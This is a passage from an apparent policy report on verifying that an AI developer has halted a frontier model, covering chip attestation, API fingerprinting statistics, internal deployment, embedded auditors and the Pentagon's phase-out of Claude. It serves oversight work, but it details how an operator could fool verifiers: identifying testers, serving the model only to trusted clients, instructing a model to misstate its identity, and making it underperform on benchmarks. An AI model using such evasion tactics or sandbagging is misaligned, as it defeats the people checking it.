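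American legislation has the same focus. The Chip Security Act would require some way to check whether anyone has diverted exported AI chips, such as inspections, company statements or signals from the chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, says NVIDIA representatives privately told him they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

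The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill allows "periodic" inspections, which an owner could prepare for by moving chips away. Lawmakers were negotiating the bill as part of the annual defense bill, with a final text expected in December. On December 3, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China, which committee members also want in the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

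Even if it passes, the act would do little to help verify a halt. It covers exported chips, so it wouldn't help China check chips in the United States. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft put off measures such as throttling chips or collecting data on their use until after further study.

Work on checking what chips do is at the pilot stage. Amodo, the engineering firm that supplied the hardware for Kimpson's power measurements, is building a system that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200s. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* also describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods on H100 servers and publishes its failures as well as its successes.

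Amodo is also working on memory wipes, which come closer than most methods to proving that a machine is not running something. In the usual version, the verifier fills the machine's memory with random data and asks for it back. A correct answer means there was no room for anything else. On a DGX B300, filling 0.6 terabytes of GPU memory would leave too little space for all of K3.1 Pro. The check would have to run continually, because the operator could reload M from a disk within minutes.

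### Tampering, and how long the remedies would take

People with physical access have defeated some attestation hardware, and an operator has physical access to all of its own chips. The verifier also has to trust the chips' maker, which could sign false reports if it had kept copies of the keys. This is a serious problem between the United States and China because each would be relying on the other's suppliers.

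Baker and colleagues recommend simpler, dedicated security circuits that outside experts have tried to break, along with seals, cameras and random inspections. Flaws in the hardware itself usually can't be fixed after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Ansari argues that since no chip can resist every attack, the aim should be to make tampering leave traces, as nuclear inspectors do. This approach works better against large violations than small ones. If an operator has tampered with eight of a site's 50,000 chips and inspectors examine 500 at random, they have about an 8% chance of picking at least one of the eight. Twelve such inspections in a year would raise that chance to 62%.

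Devices that inspectors could add to existing data centers might be ready first. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration gateway in a few months. Ansari cites a forecast that sealed processors will take several years to reach high physical security. Chips that measure their own work are estimated to need 18 months to four years of development, then another four years before enough of them are in use. If chip makers had started in December 2026, enough would be in use sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

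## What can an outsider learn by querying the rival's service?

An outsider needs only an account to query the rival's public service, while attestation, network taps and re-runs all need the operator's help. A firm checking on its rival may therefore have little other evidence.

### Does anything still answer?

A verifier can send M's API a short request every few minutes, from several countries and under several accounts. It should also try the operator's apps and any partner that sells access to M. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined seven companies that host other developers' models, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If M answers through any of these routes after the halt was due to begin, the halt is incomplete.

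An error message is much weaker evidence, because the operator's own staff might still be using M, or the service might be broken. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI outages, has confirmed 2,977 incidents from official status pages and archived copies. Companies write their own status pages, so a notice that M is offline only repeats the operator's claim. The pages can also be incomplete. *AIDA* includes four cloud outages from late April 2026 with no confirmed end time.

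Some network companies publish estimates of how many people look up or visit a web address. If the operator promised to stop all its public AI services and did so, these figures should collapse. An outsider can learn little from them about M alone, because the operator still serves other models from the same addresses and encryption hides which model a request is for.

Even an answer under M's name may come from a different model. Abraham and Bucknall report that the API name "deepseek-chat" has worked since May 2024, although the Chinese company DeepSeek has replaced the model behind it several times. Unofficial resellers are even less reliable. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) report that *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested some resellers that claim to sell closed models, and about 46% of their services failed an identity check. One service sold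 as OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared to be a small Chinese model. A reseller that still offers M after the halt may therefore be selling a different model under M's name, so the offer does not prove that the operator is still running M.

### Comparing two sets of answers

To find out which model is answering, the verifier has to study its answers, a method known as fingerprinting. Asking the model its name doesn't work well. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models usually gave only their family and developer, and that a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" often made them name the wrong ones. An operator faking a rollback could add a similar instruction to M in minutes.

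Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced a statistical test that has become the usual starting point. The verifier sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the model that should be running, and collects several answers to each. It then compares the answers in pairs, counting the positions where both have the same token, and calculates

distance = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the service's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

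If the same model wrote both sets of answers, each answer should be about as similar to those in the other set as to those in its own, and the distance between the sets should be close to zero.

Suppose the prompt asks for a color in one word, so that two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The reference model answers "blue" three times and "green" once. The service answers "green" three times and "blue" once. Within each set, three of the six pairs match, for an average similarity of 0.5. Between the sets, six of the 16 pairs match, for an average of 0.375. The distance is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25.

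Chance could also produce a distance of 0.25. To find out how often, the verifier pools the eight answers and divides them into two groups of four in every possible way. Of the 70 ways, 34 give a distance of at least 0.25. Chance alone would therefore produce a distance this large 49% of the time, so the result is no evidence of a different model. With 40 answers from each source in the same proportions, the probability falls to about one in 67,000.

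Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, with an average of ten answers to each and up to 50 tokens per answer. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, their test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for changes such as compressing the model or adding a hidden watermark to its text. Replacing one model with another was easier to detect. The test detected every such swap except some within Meta's Llama family, where it distinguished Llama-3 8B from Llama-3.1 8B only 76% of the time.

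Those two are successive releases of the same size, so they are the closest match to a rollback. At that rate, an operator that kept serving M in place of its predecessor would pass one test in four. If the results of three tests with new prompts were independent, that operator would have a 1.4% chance of passing all three, but an honest operator would have a 14% chance of failing at least one.

The researchers also tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 per test. Eleven gave answers that differed measurably from those of Meta's published weights, some by as much as answers from a different model would. The test doesn't reveal the reason, which could be compression, a bug or an undisclosed setting. A failed test therefore justifies asking the operator for an explanation but doesn't prove that the operator cheated.

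### When only some of the answers come from M

An operator could use the older model for most requests and save M for its best customers. This would make the test much less effective. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of answers from a compressed model and 80% from the original, Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance.

Making the test more sensitive risks accusing honest companies, because they run the same model in different ways. Zhang and colleagues compared companies that host the same open model and could tell them apart in 14 of 15 pairings. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to allow for these differences. It scores each answer by how unlikely the claimed model would be to produce it. A host's settings tend to raise or lower all its scores together, so the method first corrects for any shift across the whole batch. It then counts the answers that still look very unlikely and flags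 the host if there are more than an honest host would produce under a range of common settings.

In tests on 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. The table shows how often the method, using 200 requests and the hosts' default settings, detected a secret substitute for the open model Qwen3.8-27B.

| Secret substitute | Detected at 10% of answers | Detected at 25% of answers |
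|---|---|---|
| Another company's model | 100% | 100% |
| Smaller model from the same family | 99% | 100% |
| Previous release, run by an outside host | 69% | 98% |
| Previous release, run by its developer | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows are the most relevant to a rollback, although they test an older model served in place of a newer one, and a cheating rival would do the opposite. Both rows use the same substitute model, but the method often detected it through one host and almost never through the other. Doubling the number of requests didn't help detect the developer's version at 10%.

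Zhang and colleagues ask the service for random numbers or strings instead. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each favors different answers. Suppose M secretly answers 1% of requests, and half its answers are recognizable because the older model would almost never give them. Then 600 requests give a 95% chance of detecting M, by the same formula as for random checks of network records. If M answers one request in 10,000, the verifier needs about 60,000 requests.

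In a trial with 17 models, the researchers sent 80 requests to simulated services that took 30% of their answers from a substitute. They detected 85% of the substitutions, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. Those figures cover only the 218 of 272 model pairs that were different enough to test this way. The excluded pairs included close relatives, such as models within the GPT-4 family, and M and its predecessor may well be equally close.

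### Closed models need recordings made in advance

The weights of Llama and Qwen are public, so anyone can produce reference answers. If M and its predecessor are closed, only the operator can run them, so a verifier without the operator's cooperation needs answers it recorded earlier. Gao and colleagues' test can use those answers as the reference. A rival that might later need to check a rollback should therefore record both models' answers while both are on sale. If it has recorded only M's answers, it can test whether the service still behaves like M, but not whether the older model has replaced it.

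An outsider can regularly record a service's responses very cheaply. Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the answer. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and tracked these probabilities. At GPT-4.1's prices, this would cost $0.14 a year for each service. They found 37 suspected changes. When they asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two refused to give details and two didn't reply. The method's main limitation is that only 23% of the services they could reach return these probabilities.

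A later method needs only the service's answers. It uses inputs for which the two most likely first tokens are so nearly tied that rounding differences decide which one appears, even with random sampling turned off. Even a small change to the model's weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then always gives the same first token.

If the two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model gives the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time. The chance of that happening on all five of five such inputs is about 0.1% (0.25 to the fifth power), so 15 very short answers with this pattern are fairly strong evidence of a change.

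Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, used this method to monitor 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another with twice as many parameters. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 a year per service.

Both methods can often detect a single step of further training. They are therefore good at detecting when an operator changes a model it promised to leave alone, but poor at confirming a rollback, because an operator could retrain M very slightly and the tests would correctly show a change. Making M match recordings of the older model is much harder.

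Those recordings can become outdated. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment on a date-stamped version of GPT-4o that gave opposite results in May and June 2026. It attributes the reversal to an unannounced update by OpenAI. The probability tracking had found no change in the same version between June and December 2025. Verifiers should therefore keep recording until the day of the rollback.

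*KBF* (2026) uses another kind of fingerprint, identifying models by asking ordinary factual questions at the limits of their knowledge. To check a rollback, the verifier could ask about events after the older model's training ended. Correct answers with web search turned off would suggest that M is still running, or that the operator has updated the older model. Wrong answers would prove little, because the operator could instruct M to withhold the correct ones.

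### What throttling looks like from outside

A limit on speed is fairly easy to test. The verifier asks for a long answer, times it and divides the number of tokens by the seconds taken. If the agreed limit is 50 tokens per second and several long answers arrive at 80, the operator has broken its promise. Slow answers are weaker evidence of compliance, because heavy traffic also slows a service.

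Limits on computing per answer are harder to check. Many closed models reason at length before they answer but show users only a summary, as *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out. The bill may list the hidden tokens, but the operator writes the bill and could falsify it. The verifier can still time the whole response and see where long answers break off. Methods that measure only the first token would miss a service that throttles only by shortening its answers at busy times.

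Benchmark scores can reveal a large cut in ability. Cai and colleagues tested several models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% and the smaller Llama-3 8B scored 62.8%, so swapping one for the other would be obvious. Compressing the 70B model to 8 bits only lowered its score to 77.8%.

A rollback may fall between these cases. On Moonshot's long coding tasks, for example, K3.1 Pro beats K3 by only about five percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% false-alarm rate, a verifier would need to give each model about 1,400 different tasks. Testing both models on the same tasks would require fewer, but long coding tasks are expensive to run.

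The operator can also make the model do badly on purpose, so a low score applies only to the version the tester was given. A score well above the agreed ceiling is still good evidence of a breach.

If the operator has promised to serve only people on a list, the verifier can test this by querying from accounts that aren't on it. A limit on the total number of answers is almost impossible to check this way, since each account shows only its own traffic. To check that limit, the verifier would have to combine rough traffic estimates with evidence from inside the data centers.

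### Testing without being recognized

All these tests assume that the verifier gets the same service as everyone else. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest company could recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the model it claims to run. After a halt, an operator could sort accounts in a similar way, showing an error to suspected testers and serving M to other customers. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) argues that a company with a large model can always fool an auditor who sees only the model's answers, with little loss of accuracy. It concludes that regulators need access to more than the answers.

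Testers can try to look like ordinary customers. The cheapest tests are often the easiest to recognize, because few customers ask for random numbers 80 times or send the letter "x" every hour. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each prompt only once and uses prompts like those of real users. That test needs the model's weights, but a verifier checking a closed model could still copy its prompts.

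The verifier could also recruit real customers, with old accounts and normal habits, to pass on the answers they get. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) discusses a similar check for audits of whether a model treats different groups fairly. The auditor compares some of the answers the company gave it with answers to the same questions from the public API or a crowd of helpers. If the company falsifies 10% of its answers, an auditor that compares 50 at random has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one false answer.

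That calculation assumes that an honest operator's model would give the same answer both times, which chatbots often don't. A verifier could instead use Gao and colleagues' test to compare a batch of answers from known testers with a batch from volunteers. This would work for a closed model even if nobody had recorded its answers earlier, because both batches come from the live service. A clear difference would show that the operator treats testers differently, but not which model either group gets.

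Volunteers may not all be trustworthy. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes that auditors who work together can ask more questions and cover more ground, but warns that one of them may be secretly helping the company. Contracts may also discourage outside testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that may have this effect. Such terms are meant to exclude rival firms, so a halt agreement should explicitly allow testing.

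The operator could also train M to imitate the older model. Zhang and colleagues cite a demonstration that further training can make a weaker model pass as a stronger one in fingerprinting tests. Imitating a model on a few known questions should be much easier than on everything, so the verifier should keep its questions secret and change them often.

Recruiting volunteers works best against an operator that still sells M widely, because the operator can't easily tell which of a million customers are passing M's answers to the verifier. If only 20 trusted clients had access, the verifier would have to recruit one of them.

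## What if the public product stops but internal use continues?

An operator that takes M off the market can still let its own staff use it. If the agreement requires only that M leave public service, this doesn't violate it. The operator loses M's sales but keeps the model, the people who know how to use it, and the chips. Suppose serving customers took 30 of the 100 megawatts at each of the three sites. Ending that service would free about 45,000 chips, and the operator could speed up its research by giving some of them to its own researchers.

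### What a model is worth to its own developer

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on internal use. Claude now writes about 90% of the company's code, according to *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), a LeMagIT article on Anthropic's stock-market filing. In September 2026, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

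Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Writing most of the code does not speed up research to the same degree. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic said AI had made its internal research significantly faster but not yet, it believed, twice as fast. By November it was calling a drastic acceleration "imminent", according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). All these figures come from Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares and so had a reason to make Claude look productive.

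Models that no customer can use have also produced important results. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found a new quantum attack on some of the mathematics behind encryption meant to resist quantum computers, although the attack does not break the American standards. Google DeepMind used an internal version of Gemini 4 to prove one case of a number theory conjecture from the 1980s. OpenAI and Anthropic have also told the US government about weaknesses in cryptography and restricted access to the findings. A rival could not have discovered this work by querying a public service.

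Secret research may also become more valuable the longer a halt lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI during which the supply of computing keeps growing. As it grows, a country that cheats needs less time to reach the level at which the frontier was paused, so its rival has less time to respond.

### How few chips internal use needs

Suppose M is the size of K3.1 Pro and the operator keeps it running for 1,000 researchers, each using ten AI agents at once. If each server handles 64 requests at a time, as in Openzeka's test, the 10,000 agents need 157 servers. Those servers hold 1,256 chips, or 0.8% of the chips at the three sites, and draw 2.5 megawatts.

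This estimate may be too low, because research agents read long files. Lambda measured a much slower rate with long prompts, and at that rate the same amount of text would take about 1,900 servers, or a tenth of the chips. The methods that Baker and colleagues designed for uses of thousands of chips could cover the larger estimate, but probably not the smaller one.

Researchers also need chips for experiments. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites Barnett's study of the technical innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop about half of those innovations. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project to advance the frontier would eventually need more chips and become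 easier to detect.

### What outsiders stop seeing

Once M has no customers, nobody outside the company can report that it still answers, measure its speed or compare its answers with old recordings. Traffic estimates and outage reports no longer help either. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that outsiders then learn only what the company chooses to disclose.

Even a leaked answer might be hard to identify as M's. According to the same paper, companies configure internal models differently from public ones and give the internal models privileged access to company systems. Recordings of the public version of M might therefore not match the version that staff use.

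### The Pentagon and Claude

A developer may not know how a government is using its model. The US military used Claude partly through Palantir, a software contractor. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic executive asked someone at Palantir whether the raid had involved Claude, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know what role Claude had played in a strike that killed 120 children at an Iranian school. Even an honest statement from a developer might therefore reveal very little about what an army is doing with its model.

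The same military reportedly kept using an AI system after an order to stop. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after a dispute over the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Within hours, US Central Command was using Anthropic's Claude in strikes on Iran, including to identify targets, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026).

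CBS News's *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* also cited two sources who said US forces had used Claude in the attack and were still using it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said on March 17 that it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

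This may not have breached the order, because Trump had allowed six months for a phase-out. But Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reports that the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had suggested the change must be immediate. One of Reuters' sources said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. According to Scientific American, staff have to remove each connection to Claude separately, and any replacement needs security approval before it can enter a classified system.

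On September 10, two weeks after the six months had run out, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said about 90% of the transition was complete. He said all the work on Maven, the military's targeting platform, had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, Palantir's technology chief said the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models at all (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Both were describing their own organizations' work, and a rival government would have had only their statements to rely on.

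The Pentagon wanted to drop Claude and could replace it with models from OpenAI and xAI. A halt that covered all such models would leave an army without a substitute and give its commanders a stronger reason to delay. The agreement would need a deadline for each military system, or the verifier couldn't tell a permitted phase-out from a violation.

### What companies have to disclose

Existing disclosure rules treat internal use as a safety risk. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) also lists New York's RAISE Act and the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI among the sources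 of periodic private reports.

These rules would give a verifier little help. The reports go to regulators in the developer's own market, not to a rival, and a summary of risks need not include which models staff have used recently. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* adds that most legal duties begin only when a company releases a system externally.

Charnock and colleagues think there is still little guidance on what developers should reveal. They propose disclosing a model's capabilities, how the company uses it, the safety measures around it, and who oversees it. Information about use would help most in verifying a halt. An agreement could require the operator to list every model its staff can use, with the number of users and the chip-hours each model takes. The verifier could compare that list with its own account of the chips. But an operator that wanted to hide M would leave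 it off the list, so the verifier would still have to look inside the company.

### Methods for checking a ban on research

Scher, a researcher at MIRI, has cataloged 28 ways to check or support a ban on certain AI research. The methods are meant to detect forbidden research rather than a forbidden model, because Scher assumes that companies could go on serving existing models. Several could still help with a halt, and the last column of the table shows how they apply to M.

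| Method | What it exposes | How ready it is | Could it reveal internal use of M? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statements from at least five employees in different divisions | Very little | Ready and cheap | Only if someone refuses to lie |
| Records handed over on request | Selected notes, code changes and chip logs | Similar rules exist for chemical weapons | Yes, if the records are complete |
| Code review by AI | Code, experiment logs and research documents | Similar tools exist, but inspectors can't yet be sure a review always happens | Yes, if the code or logs mention M |
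| Monitoring software on work devices | Much of what staff do at work | Common, but not with outside inspectors | Yes, on those devices |
| Automatic screening of prompts and answers | Everything users ask and the model writes | Companies do this already, but can't easily prove that it covers everything | Perhaps, on monitored chips |
| Chips that run only approved models | Which models the chips run | Needs more research | It would block M on those chips |

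The more informative methods are generally more intrusive. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Automated reviews could reduce that risk by showing inspectors only suspected violations. Scher rates automated review of code and of the requests models receive among the best options for companies that have declared themselves. Auditors stationed inside a company could also examine its records, but this would intrude more on its privacy.

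Screening prompts and answers would need some changes to work for a halt. A program designed to recognize forbidden research would not flag someone using M to plan a budget, although any use of M would break the agreement. The verifier would have to identify which model produced each answer, perhaps by re-running a sample of prompts on the model that the operator claims to have used.

Restricting chips to approved models comes closest to what a halt requires, but it depends on the chips correctly reporting which model they run. The nearest precedent is copy-protection software for films and music, which Scher says has a poor record.

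Inspectors could also look for the results of secret work. If the operator used M on a small hidden cluster to invent a better way to train models, it would want to use that technique on its largest clusters. Inspectors reviewing the training code there might notice an undeclared technique. This could work under a ban on research, but if the operator had promised only to stop M, it could say that its staff or a permitted model had invented the technique.

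All the chip-based methods miss chips that inspectors don't know about. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem, because a hidden project could use them to run experiments and have AI models work on research ideas.

### Many users leave many records

Some internal use would be hard to hide. If 1,000 researchers used M every day, they would leave traces in access logs, chip schedules, code changes, budgets and messages to colleagues. Scher notes that researchers benefit from recording their ideas and experiments, so inspectors with a search warrant could look for those records. The operator would have to falsify all these records consistently, and any of the researchers might reveal the use.

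The verifier could also check whether work inside the company had changed. If M wrote 90% of a company's code, a real halt should make engineers produce much less code or switch visibly to another model. If neither happened, inspectors would have good reason to ask how the company was still writing so much. But a permitted model nearly as good as M could hide the difference.

The Pentagon's experience gives this argument some support, since reporters learned within days that US forces were still using Claude. But the forces had an official phase-out period and less reason for secrecy than an operator breaking a treaty. The reporters were also working in a country where newspapers can publish such reports.

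A smaller project would leave fewer records. Baker and colleagues say that interviews and similar methods depend on how many accomplices a cheat needs and whether they will lie. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people could plausibly help to advance frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to concentrate on. But Scher expects that number to matter less as AI takes over the research, and a secret project that now needs both experts and chips may later need only chips.

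If 20 people could direct the 10,000 agents that 1,000 researchers had been using, the project would still need 157 servers, but it would have 980 fewer users whose accounts, messages and memories could reveal it.

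## Could cloud providers, chip makers, auditors or inspectors vouch for a halt?

A secret project run by 20 people has few witnesses inside the operator, but it still needs chips, and outsiders may know something about them. A cloud company may be renting them out, a manufacturer must have sold them, and an auditor or inspector may have the right to examine them.

| Third party | What it can see | What it can do | Whom it answers to | What it would miss |
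|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Accounts, chip-hours, bills, data volumes | Suspend a customer | Shareholders, customers, its home government | What customers' chips compute; other companies' machines |
| Chip maker | Sales, repairs, some data from chips in use | Withhold chips, repairs and updates | Shareholders, its home government | Resold chips; which models the chips run |
| Auditor | Whatever its contract allows | Publish, or resign | Usually the company that let it in | Sites and records outside the contract |
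| International inspector | Chips, seals, camera footage and staff at declared sites | Report a violation | The states in the agreement | Undeclared sites |

### Cloud providers

A cloud company bills by the hour, so it has to know who rents its chips and for how long. If M's operator rented its three sites, the provider could confirm the day the operator gave up the 45,000 chips that had served the public. But if the operator kept the chips, the provider couldn't tell whether they were running M or a permitted model, because providers usually promise not to look at what their customers store or compute. A provider that sells M through its own service, as Amazon, Microsoft and Google do with some other developers' models, can shut that service down itself and confirm that it has done so.

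A cloud provider can establish some facts about a customer's activity from its own records, as Microsoft did with the Israeli military in 2025. On August 6 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was keeping recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft ordered a review, and on September 25 its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. Smith said the reviewers had examined Microsoft's business records, such as financial records and internal messages, but not the customer's content. The records supported parts of the reporting, including that the ministry used Microsoft's AI services and its storage in the Netherlands.

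So the provider could confirm what kind of service the customer was using and where, but not what the recordings contained. Smith acknowledged that the journalists' sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. Microsoft also took 50 days to act, even though outsiders had told it where to look. A provider might never notice an operator secretly running M on one rented server.

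Cutting off a customer doesn't necessarily end the activity either. According to the Guardian, the unit moved up to 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Netherlands within days of the August report and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. K3.1 Pro's file is about 5,000 times smaller. Microsoft had said in May that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

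### Chip makers

Sales records are the most useful evidence a chip maker can offer. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests forcing the leading makers to hand over detailed records of production and sales, which inspectors would compare with the computing at declared projects. The comparison could expose a large hidden project, but it would be much less useful for finding eight chips, because the records often name a server manufacturer or distributor instead of the final owner, and some chips break or change hands.

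A chip maker can refuse to sell more chips or repair old ones, but that would take months or years to affect a halted site with plenty of spares. It may be unable to switch off chips it has already sold. NVIDIA said in August 2025 that its GPUs contained no kill switches, after China's internet regulator questioned it about one of its chips.

Wasil and colleagues cite NVIDIA's attempt to control how buyers used its chips. In 2021 it sold graphics cards that detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and slowed it down. NVIDIA soon released a driver that accidentally removed the limit from one type of card, and by May 2022 miners had software that could bypass it. Ethereum mining is also easier to recognize than M, because it repeats one distinctive calculation, while M does much the same arithmetic as a permitted model.

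### Auditors inside the company

An auditor can look at records that a cloud provider or chip maker never sees. Until recently, outside experts mostly tested models before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes such tests on early versions of its models, beginning with GPT-4. These tests measure what a model can do, so they cannot show whether the company is still running it. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let evaluators work inside their companies.

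Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He called this the key step in making any commitment to slow AI development verifiable, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

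| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR employees | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Within a scope agreed with each evaluator |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove some sensitive information | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

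Anthropic's broader access is more useful for verifying a halt, since an auditor with a narrow scope might never see the records that would reveal M. The right to request a delay also matters more than it would for an ordinary safety report, because a rival that will stay halted only as long as M does needs to hear of a violation within days.

Both arrangements improve on METR's earlier terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have redacted the review or stopped its publication, though it did neither. When a company has such a veto, a verifier who never sees a report can't tell whether the auditor found nothing, found a violation or never finished. A halt agreement could avoid this by requiring the auditor to issue a statement on a fixed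 day each month and treating a missing statement as an alarm.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first report from inside the company, shows how much redaction can remove even without a veto. According to the report, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which METR was allowed to disclose. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other AI developers, but in a halt between competitors, one of those developers is the reader who most needs the evidence.

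A verifier may be able to accept the auditors' conclusion without seeing the evidence if the conclusion is simple enough. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or three times would not surprise it. Whether M is running, by contrast, has a yes-or-no answer, and the agreement could fix the wording in advance: "M produced no output on the systems we examined between these dates." That sentence would contain no secrets for the operator to redact, but the verifier would still need to know which systems the auditors had examined.

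The work also took few people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for just over 11 weeks, or roughly 1,100 hours of work. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. M's three sites would use 277 million chip-hours in the same period, so a team of that size would depend heavily on the operator's logs and on software to search them.

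Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The essay quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Anthropic announced the new terms a month after the essay appeared, but they don't remove these problems. Unlike a supervisor that a bank can't remove, METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

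METR took no money from Anthropic for the November report, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. A commercial auditor that hopes to keep a client might find it harder to avoid financial dependence.

More companies should soon have auditors. On December 3, 2026, the White House published deadlines that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee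 that reviews compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work. Since the deadlines concern safety, a company could meet all of them without letting anyone check whether a particular model is running.

### Inspectors, seals and cameras

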